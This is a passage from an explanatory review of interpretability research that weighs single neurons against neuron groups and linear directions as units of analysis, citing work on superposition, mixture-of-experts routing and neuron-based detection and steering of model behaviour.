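Shone and Dunlap looked at what a neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model was active for both a password-cracking tool and the fourth Gospel. In both cases it made the word "John" more likely, since the tool is called John the Ripper and the Gospel is the Gospel of John. Someone who looked only at the inputs might miss this shared effect and conclude that the neuron mixes two concepts.

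They also found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, and that these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Here people can name what the neurons represent, but a group of neurons stores the fact. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2026) supports the case for groups more directly. In three language models, features built from neurons that are active together changed the models' behaviour more effectively than features learned by a second network, and related features often shared the same combinations of neurons.

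Small parts may also be too numerous to give much understanding of the whole. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply by inneratom-ai (2026), measures how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep its loss from rising by more than 2.9%. Across the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because the largest model has many more neurons.

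The reply also suggests that routing makes some neurons look more selective than they are. An expert's neurons receive only the tokens the router sends them, and these tokens may already be alike. In two mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked almost as selective when a standard grouping method, rather than the router, sorted the tokens. inneratom-ai has not yet repeated this check on the model Tigges and colleagues studied.

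Others object that the new findings leave most of the problem unsolved. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models.

Both sides could be partly right, each about a different part of the same model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference between concepts, and partly because compression is much more necessary in the residual stream. This fits Godfrey and colleagues' finding that single units lose their advantage where there is no activation function.

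The main alternative to neurons is to treat directions, meaning fixed combinations of activations, as the basic parts, but this is also disputed. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single direction that made a language model perform four different tasks. The task depended on how strongly Hewitt added the direction to the activations, which should not happen if the direction has one fixed meaning.

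Single neurons can be useful even if they are not the only useful parts of a network. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used them to detect harmful text and to change models' behaviour. They generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The classifiers' advantage may come partly from the labels and partly from combining information that no single neuron has. For changing behaviour, single neurons worked about as well as trained methods.
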